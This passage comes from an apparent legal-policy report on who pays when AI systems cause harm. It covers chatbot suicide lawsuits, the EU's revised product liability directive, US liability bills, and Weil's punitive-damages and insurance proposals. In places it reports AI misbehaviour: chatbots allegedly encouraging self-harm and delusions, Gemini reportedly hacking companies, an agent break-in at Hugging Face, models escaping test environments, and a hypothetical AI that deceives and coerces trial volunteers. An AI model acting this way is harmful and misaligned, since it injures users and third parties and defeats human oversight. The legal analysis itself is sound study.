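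The Raines argue that OpenAI already had such tools. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI's moderation system flagged Adam's messages but did not intervene. If these allegations are true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was technically impossible.

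A developer could still argue that the safer design was unreasonable. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million conversations involve someone planning suicide, and that a filter catches 900 of them but also wrongly interrupts 1% of the rest. It would interrupt about 100,000 harmless conversations, or 111 for each dangerous one it caught. That is probably acceptable to prevent deaths if the interruption only displays a helpline number, but the decision is harder if it closes the account.

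OpenAI denies responsibility, and told the court in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The court has since combined his parents' case with similar ones for pretrial handling in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve cases at first, and claimants have kept filing more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five of the later private suits. The coordinated cases were still pending in the autumn, and no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is defective.

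### Warnings, warranties and misrepresentation

A product with a sound design can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. The claimant normally must show that the developer knew or should have known about the risk, and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using Character.AI if she had known its dangers, and the court found this allegation sufficient for the claim to proceed. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" would not have warned her that a teenager might become emotionally dependent on it.

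A warranty claim requires a specific promise about the product that turns out to be false. If a developer guarantees a hospital that its model will never recommend more than the maximum dose of a drug, and the model does so, the hospital doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A statement like "our safest model yet" is probably too vague to count as a warranty. Warranty law was written mainly for sales of goods, so a developer can again argue that it provides a service. Its terms of use will also usually disclaim warranties.

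Some American courts hold a seller liable for misrepresentation when it publicly misstates an important fact about a product and someone is physically injured by relying on the statement, even if the seller believed it. This rule is stricter on sellers than fraud law, but it excludes most chatbot users because they have not relied on such a statement.

### When a user or criminal intervenes

A model's output usually causes physical injury only after a person acts on it. The claimant therefore has to prove that the injury would probably not have happened without the defect, and that the person's decision doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility. Courts have traditionally held that suicide and deliberate crimes do relieve the defendant of responsibility. The main exception is for an act that the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key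 to a guest's room can be liable if the stranger steals from the guest.

In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second argument is strong if an attacker could have found the same facts in a library, because the crime would probably have happened anyway. It is weaker if a model helped plan an attack over several weeks or strengthened the attacker's resolve.

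It is weaker still if the developer had been warned about the person. In a case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. She says that OpenAI's automated system closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but that an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. If she proves this, OpenAI can hardly claim that his later threats were unforeseeable.

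A single conversation can also raise separate questions about causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Each estate sued OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge let the case brought by Soelberg's estate continue in federal court while his mother's case continued in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that a model might encourage self-harm without encouraging violence towards others, so the outcome of one case would not necessarily decide the other.

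Under a 2025 California law, a developer can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316*, 2025). It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or did not cause it.

### Financial and emotional losses

Product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage. If an AI agent mistakenly cancels a shop's orders and the shop loses $50,000 in sales, the owner usually has to rely on the contract with the developer, which may limit compensation to a few months' fees.

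Courts exclude purely financial losses partly because one mistake can affect an almost unlimited number of people. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak forced thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover those losses in negligence, because it saw no clear way to decide which ones should be paid. A model that gives the same bad financial advice to a million people would raise a similar problem. Fraud is an exception, so a customer who lost money by relying on a deliberate lie could sue.

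Plaintiffs in some states also have difficulty recovering for emotional harm. A federal court dismissed a gambler's addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings in December 2025 because New York law requires physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Someone who became dependent on a chatbot but suffered no physical harm might lose for the same reason.

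The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A222A* would narrow the gap for financial losses. A business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative could not disclaim liability when the chatbot's misleading information costs a customer money. The business could avoid liability by correcting the information and remedying the harm within 30 days of being told.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

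Winning a lawsuit doesn't help a claimant much if the defendant can't pay. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced in October 2026 that it was bankrupt, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced several suits over the deaths of young users, though it is unclear how much the suits contributed to its failure. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

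In bankruptcy, people with injury claims are usually paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings. If three families had each proved losses of $20 million, the whole sale price would cover little more than half of the $60 million they were owed. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets can generally take them free of earlier claims, so the service may continue while the families share whatever is left.

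This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a much smaller scale than a catastrophe. It also explains why claimants want to sue suppliers. Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal with Character Technologies in August 2024 and could pay almost any award. Liability gives suppliers a reason to check how their customers use a model. Without it, a frontier developer could leave the riskiest uses to startups with few assets.

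### Product liability in the hypothetical case

Nobody has a product liability claim over the hypothetical developer's skipped test until the model injures someone, however dishonest the developer's report was.

Suppose the skipped test would have checked the model's medical advice, and a user dies after following a dangerous recommendation. His family would have to prove that the test would probably have saved him. If the test had a 60% chance of revealing the fault, and there was a 90% chance that the developer would then have fixed it, the chance that the test would have prevented his death is 54%, just above the 50% threshold in a civil court. If the test had only a 50% chance of revealing the fault, the figure falls to 45%, and the family would probably lose unless it could prove a defect without relying on the test.

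The false report would help the family's case even if the user never read it. It suggests that the developer considered the test important enough to lie about, and it could support a claim for punitive damages, which California allows for malice, oppression or fraud. The family's lawyers could also demand the developer's internal records, so a lawsuit might expose a false report that the attorney general had missed.

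Damages would still be a weak deterrent unless many people were hurt. If a quarter of the families of those killed sued successfully and each received $10 million in compensation, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million per death. It would take 160 deaths for the damages to cancel the $400 million it gained by skipping the test. If courts also awarded punitive damages of nine times the compensation, close to the most that the US Supreme Court normally permits, 16 deaths would be enough. Courts often allow much less when the compensation is already large.

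### Breaking or meeting a safety statute

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant who can show that the defendant broke a safety statute may not have to prove carelessness separately. In California, the violation must have caused the injury, the statute must have been meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the claimant must belong to the group the statute was meant to protect.

Claimants are already trying this against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four cases that rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Intent may be hard to prove, since a developer might not have meant its chatbot to do either. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI*, a 2026 complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project, instead bases a negligence claim on the state's business code.

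SB 53 would be less useful to the family in the hypothetical case. Its safety frameworks concern only catastrophes, so a court could decide that the act was not meant to prevent one death from bad medical advice. The family could still use the developer's framework as ordinary evidence, because the developer had promised to run the test.

Complying with a safety statute usually helps a defendant without protecting it completely. A jury may consider compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but may still decide that a careful company would have done more. This seems right for laws such as SB 53, which let developers write their own frameworks. If compliance were a complete defence, a developer could limit its liability to injured people by promising very little in its framework. Federal drug regulation can block some lawsuits, but no federal agency approves AI models in a comparable way.

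### The EU's revised directive

The European Union has settled by statute several questions that American courts are still considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It keeps the strict liability of the 1985 directive it replaces, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

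The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Information such as an e-book is not a product, so the rules would still not cover the mushroom encyclopedia. They do cover chatbots, although a court may have to decide when a wrong answer is a defect in the software.

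A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectation test, and the claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its software updates introduce. If a hacker exploits a weakness in the product, that doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

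The largest change for AI is that a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence. Cutajar (2026) explains in *Defective By Design* that the disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and that courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document. Courts can also require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

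Courts must presume that a product is defective if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* sets out part of this list. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

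In the hypothetical case, a European user's family could ask for the records of the medical test. The developer would have to admit that none existed or risk a presumption that its model was defective. The developer might try the directive's defence for risks that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would fail if the skipped test would have revealed the fault.

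Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Someone who loses only money by following a model's bad advice can't claim, and neither can a company whose systems a model damages.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these claimants. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove in national courts. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in late 2025, amid wider concern about over-regulation. These claimants must now rely on each country's ordinary law.

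The revised directive may also take effect at different times in different countries, because each has to write it into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). A model already on the market stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially changes it.

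### American proposals

Two proposals in Congress would likewise subject AI systems to product liability by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or supplying an unreasonably dangerous product. The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

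The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, testing, and unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in a model. A developer that skipped a test could therefore face a claim over the model's design. The claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. But the clause requiring this proof refers to careless design, so it is unclear whether it also applies to strict liability. If it doesn't, most claimants would choose strict liability to avoid having to prove an alternative.

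The bill defines harm to include financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, a much broader definition than in ordinary product liability. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights. If a developer were insolvent, a claimant could recover from the business that deployed its system. A product that broke a safety statute would automatically count as defective for the risks the statute addressed, while compliance with the statute would only be evidence in the developer's favour.

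In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page draft bill that combines her proposals with those of colleagues from both parties (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). Its product liability rules list the same four grounds for liability as the AI LEAD Act (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). The draft would also impose a general duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

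New Jersey's A5607 is much stricter. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that a chatbot provider would be liable for "any injury" a user suffers from using its chatbot, however careful the provider had been. The bill doesn't clearly require a defect, so a literal reading might make a provider liable if a user sprained an ankle after following sensible advice to take up running. "Provider" also includes businesses that merely make a chatbot available, such as a shop with an automated assistant on its website.

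| | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn's draft | New Jersey A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft | Passed one committee |
| Systems covered | Almost all AI systems | AI systems | Chatbots |
| Who can sue for injuries | Individuals, states and the federal government | Individuals, states and the federal government | Users |
| Must the claimant prove carelessness or a defect? | Yes, or a broken warranty | Yes, or a broken warranty | Not clearly |

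Illinois legislators have proposed both approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) has the same strict rule as A5607, while a separate Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act is closer to the AI LEAD Act. The second, narrower rule seems better for general-purpose models. A provider that must pay for every injury, including those no better design could prevent, in effect insures its users. It might respond by stopping its model from discussing health or exercise at all, even though the model's advice helps far more people than it hurts.

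### Effects on safety and innovation

Economists disagree about whether product liability makes products safer. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that it may do little good for widely sold products. Customers avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators set safety standards, and insurance already compensates many victims. Studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine had not found that liability made them safer. Legal and administrative costs also come to about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

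Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that evidence from three industries was too thin to support such a broad conclusion. They also argued that Polinsky and Shavell had overlooked many benefits of lawsuits, such as uncovering dangers that regulators and customers didn't know about. In their view, the law also exists to let injured people hold those who wronged them to account, a purpose that a study of accident rates can't measure.

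Polinsky and Shavell's argument seems weaker for frontier AI than for cars. It depends on customers and regulators knowing how safe a product is, but developers hold most of the evidence about their models, and American regulators don't approve models before release. Polinsky and Shavell's point about legal costs still applies, especially to cases that need experts to explain how a model works.

Liability may also discourage useful inventions. Galasso and Luo (2022) studied this in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, using a shock to the American market for medical implants. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of them failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but its legal costs far exceeded what it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other large suppliers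 soon stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

Galasso and Luo compared patenting of implants with patenting of other medical technologies before and after 1990, and found that implant patenting fell by about 36% relative to the others. The main damage was to the companies that needed the materials. They found no significant fall in patents for the materials themselves, perhaps because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

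The comparison with AI is close in one respect, because Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves Google as the obvious company to sue, just as Vitek's left DuPont. If frontier developers had to pay for every injury caused by their customers' apps, they might refuse to supply small but risky markets, such as apps for people with serious mental illness. But they are unlikely to stop supplying businesses in general, because those sales are a large part of their revenue. A fall in patents doesn't show that patients were worse off, since some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous.

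Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that American manufacturers facing low or moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose, probably to make their products safer. Research spending fell only when liability costs were very high. A moderate rule for AI models might make suppliers liable when they knew of a danger or helped to build the defective app, but not merely because the app used their model. Congress took a similar approach to implants in 1998, when it protected suppliers of raw materials from most lawsuits unless they had also made or sold the implant or had failed to meet the agreed specifications.

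## Liability to third parties and for catastrophic harm

Many of the people an AI model could injure will never have used it. An agent might disable the computers of a hospital that has no contract with the developer, or a criminal might follow a model's advice to poison strangers. Most American states let bystanders sue over defective products. A bystander who can't prove a defect has to rely on negligence, or on the strict liability that courts apply to unusually dangerous activities. Even if victims win their lawsuits, no developer could pay for the largest harms.

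### Negligence towards strangers

A developer is negligent only towards people to whom it owes a duty of care, and states disagree about how far that duty extends. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a damages award against the station because it should have foreseen that the contest would make listeners drive dangerously. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court was concerned about making the companies liable to an almost limitless group of victims for crimes many steps removed from the original sale.

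Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) surveyed this area of law for the research organisation RAND in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They conclude that developers already risk substantial liability if they are careless in building, testing, storing or releasing an advanced model. Careless storage matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. They are less sure about liability for harm that other people cause by misusing a model, and expect it to vary by state. Judging by the radio and gun cases, a victim of misuse would have a better chance of winning in California than in New York.

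Once a duty exists, the claimant must show carelessness. A well-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. By this standard, the hypothetical developer was careless if skipping its safety test added a 1-in-100 chance of a $100 billion accident. If the added chance was only 1 in 1,000, the developer might have a defence, although its promise to run the test would count against it.

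Juries rarely make such calculations, and often compare a company with its competitors instead. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that developers that lag behind the industry's best safety practices are especially exposed. They suggest that industry bodies publish new safety methods as formal standards, which would give claimants a clear benchmark to cite. But a company can be liable even if it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

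In its analysis of AB 316, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers could not foresee, so it expected courts to struggle with liability tests based on foreseeability and blame.

But each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Google has admitted that its Gemini model hacked three companies, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. After that and the Hugging Face break-in, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into a third party's computers. A developer might still make that claim about a kind of accident that has never happened before, and a catastrophe would probably be one.

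### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some disused mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable. Under the resulting rule, someone who keeps something on their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the damage its escape causes, if keeping it there is a "non-natural" use of the land.

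American courts developed this into a rule about activities, such as blasting with explosives. They usually rely on the Restatements, summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatements don't bind courts, but many states have adopted parts of them. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for a judge to weigh together. No court appears to have applied them to a frontier model, so the assessments below are predictions.

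| Factor in the Second Restatement | Training and internal testing | Running a released model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Low for most training, higher if agents can reach outside systems | High for small harms, because so many people use the model |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Disputed; stronger if the model can hack or help make weapons | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Partly met, since better isolation would prevent many escapes | Largely met, since developers can't guarantee how a model will behave |
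| Not in common usage | Probably met, since few companies do it | Probably not met |
| Unsuitable for its location | Hardly relevant | Hardly relevant |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Probably not met | Probably not met |

The Third Restatement (2010) replaces the six factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A risk can be highly significant because the potential harm is enormous, even if that harm is unlikely. The test also does not consider the activity's value to the community. Both features help claimants in a case about catastrophic risk.

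Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies only if the danger remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the terrorist clearly hasn't taken reasonable care, so the developer probably wouldn't be strictly liable. Courts have similarly refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. Strict liability fits better when a model causes harm that nobody asked it to cause.

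Even then, a court might decide that better precautions would have been enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a Chicago-area rail yard, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's maker strictly liable for shipping it, because careful handling and maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak. He reserved strict liability for risks that care can't remove, where the best response may be to do less of the activity or do it elsewhere. To avoid strict liability under this reasoning, an AI developer would have to argue that reasonable care could have contained its agents, which comes close to admitting that it was careless.

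The common-usage condition may be the largest obstacle to strict liability. More than a billion people use AI models, but only a handful of companies train frontier ones. Supporters of strict liability argue that the relevant activity is training, just as the relevant activity in blasting cases is the blasting and not the use of the roads and buildings it makes possible. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common because wires run to most buildings, even though a single company may own them all. A court could say the same of a model that serves millions of homes.

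The law professor Bryan Choi, cited in DT Next's newspaper editorial *Product liability*, notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on flying in its early days. Most states later dropped the rule for damage on the ground, as flying became safer and more ordinary. Legislators could likewise apply strict liability to frontier AI while its risks are poorly understood and revisit it later.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses that can't test or fix the underlying model. The argument about evidence is persuasive, although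 rules that force developers to disclose their records would address that problem more directly.

Strict liability under either Restatement mainly covers injury to people and damage to physical property, so it would probably not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses involved data. A company in that position can sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if its losses are large enough, but it must normally show that the defendant intended the unauthorised access.

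### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most developed case for using lawsuits against catastrophic risk, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has five steps:

1. Developers expose other people to risks without bearing the full cost, so they spend too little on safety.
2. Negligence leaves much of this risk uncovered, because claimants often can't identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Courts or legislatures should therefore make developers strictly liable.
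3. Some harms are too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. After the very worst ones, there might be no courts or claimants left.
4. Some smaller accidents come from the same faults that could cause a catastrophe.
5. Courts should therefore award punitive damages in the smaller cases, to make developers pay in advance for the catastrophes they risked.

Weil illustrates the fourth step with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. A court can award these patients compensation. But the case looks like a near miss, because a system that would do this for a minor goal might have done far worse if it had been more capable or had more ambitious goals.

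Suppose a developer with $40 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than $40 billion, so its expected liability for the catastrophe is only $4 million (the judgment-proof problem). The model is also likely to cause 20 smaller accidents of a related kind, each leading to a successful lawsuit and $2 million in compensation. To make the developer bear the whole $1 billion, courts would have to add $50 million in punitive damages to each award.

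Suppose that a $300 million precaution would halve both the number of small accidents and the chance of a catastrophe. The next table, which leaves out the $4 million, shows whether the developer would take the precaution.

| Punitive damages | Total per accident | Cost of 20 accidents | Cost of 10 accidents | Saving from the precaution | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | No |
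| Full amount ($50 million) | $52 million | $1.04 billion | $520 million | $520 million | Yes |
| Nine times compensation ($18 million) | $20 million | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | No |

The last row reflects a constitutional limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a driver within his policy limit and had wrongly assured him that his own assets were safe. A Utah jury awarded punitive damages that ended up at $145 million, on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award by 6 votes to 3 and wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's proposal needs a ratio of 25 to 1 in the table's example, and the ratio would be higher if the small accidents were rarer or less serious.

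There is some room for larger awards. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant millions. A claimant in one of Weil's cases could also point to the harm that might have happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, though it may consider the danger to them in judging how bad the conduct was. This may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio, because almost all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside the case. If a claimant's life is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-10,000 risk of their death is worth only $1,000.

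State law is a further barrier. Most states reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, but Weil would award them even against a developer that was neither malicious nor reckless. He accepts that this departs from current practice and that legislatures may have to act. A statute could give developers fair warning of the sums involved. The Court has objected to large awards partly because defendants lacked such warning. A statute could also turn the extra payment into a civil penalty that goes to the state, which would avoid both the limit on punishing for harm to people outside the lawsuit and a $50 million windfall for one patient.

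Causation raises two problems for Weil's proposal. First, the claimant has to show that the model caused the injury, which is hard if a criminal or a careless user was also involved. Weil would have courts take a broad view of what developers should foresee, so that misuse or unexpected behaviour by a model doesn't break the chain of causation. Second, the court must decide whether the accident is evidence of a catastrophic risk. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose because its source contained a typing error, the mistake is little evidence of whether the chatbot might escape human control.

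Weil proposes making the punitive award depend on how much the precautions that would prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. Without this adjustment, a developer could prevent the visible accidents without reducing the hidden danger. In the example, halving the number of accidents would save the developer $520 million even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same.

Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If a jury accepted one expert's estimate of 1 in a million instead of another's of 1 in 10,000, the punitive award in each case would fall from $50 million to $500,000. Claimants' lawyers would no doubt quote developers' executives. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's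 future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That figure concerns AI as a whole, so it would be of little use to a jury assessing a single model, and quoting it in court would lead other executives to keep their estimates private.

Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses, and that courts now in effect treat the risk as zero. Zero is surely too low, but a jury's estimate would not necessarily be better. An estimate a hundred times too high could keep a developer from releasing a useful model.

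The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. Otherwise, courts will have no earlier cases in which to award punitive damages. Weil acknowledges this limit. His proposal therefore looks more useful against faults that appear early and often than against a model that behaves well until it can do great damage.

### Compulsory insurance and the Price–Anderson Act

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay what they owed. According to Keith, the October panel in Congress discussed the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for this. The act governs liability for accidents at American nuclear plants. Private companies would not build reactors while one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress responded by requiring insurance and capping the industry's liability.

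Under the US Price-Anderson Act, compensation for a large reactor accident comes in two layers. The operator must first buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor plus 5% for legal costs. They pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year. With some 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total about $16 billion, which is also the cap on liability. Congress has promised to do what is necessary to compensate the public for damage above the cap, but has not set aside any money. In 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

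After the most serious accidents, operators must also give up most of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The scheme has never had to cover a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, which the Japanese government expected in 2016 to cost about $190 billion. The American cap is less than a tenth of that. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, and the shared layer was not needed.

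Cristian Trout argues for a similar approach in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic AI accidents up to a limit, and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have reasons to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as they have done with nuclear plants. Sharing the cost of accidents across the industry could also help. Each reactor owner helps pay for the others' accidents, so the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island. An AI developer that had to help pay for a competitor's accident would take more interest in that competitor's safety tests.

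Sharing the cost would be harder with so few companies. Five developers would each have to contribute about $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's shared layer, though the largest could afford it. Keith reports a more serious concern raised at the panel, that different companies' models may share the same weaknesses. A fault at one reactor seldom causes an accident at another on the same day, but a new way of defeating safeguards might work on every leading model, leaving all the pool's members needing money at the same time.

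Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because the technology changes quickly and there are few past losses to learn from. Some are already avoiding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Lawmakers might have to start by requiring a modest amount of cover and raise it as insurers gain experience.

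Nuclear plants differ from AI models in two other ways. A federal agency licenses and inspects every reactor, so insurance supplements regulation instead of replacing it. A reactor accident also happens at a known place, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack might never learn which model was involved. A cap on liability would defeat part of Weil's purpose, because developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap.

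### Bills that widen liability

McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, describes an unlikely coalition in favour of holding AI companies responsible. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, regard existing liability law as more effective than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may not be strong enough, and that few precedents show who must pay when an agent goes wrong. The disagreement is over whether Congress needs to change the law.

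On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), according to Targeted News Service. The draft is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents, and would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The value of a new right to sue depends on what the claimant has to prove. If a company hacked by an AI agent still had to prove that the developer was careless, it would gain little beyond a clear duty of care and access to federal court. If it only had to prove that the developer's agent caused the damage, it could win without seeing the developer's internal records.

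The SAFE AI Act is broader. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description almost exactly. Because liability would depend on the model's actions rather than the developer's intent, the standard seems closer to strict liability than to negligence, though the final text could still add a defence for developers that took reasonable care. The act would presumably not cover attacks in which a criminal deliberately used a model.

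The act would combine this liability with civil penalties, outside checks and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, and points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy argues more modestly that companies should show they have done the necessary work before a system goes into wide use, and that states should remain free to set their own safeguards.

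### Bills that narrow liability

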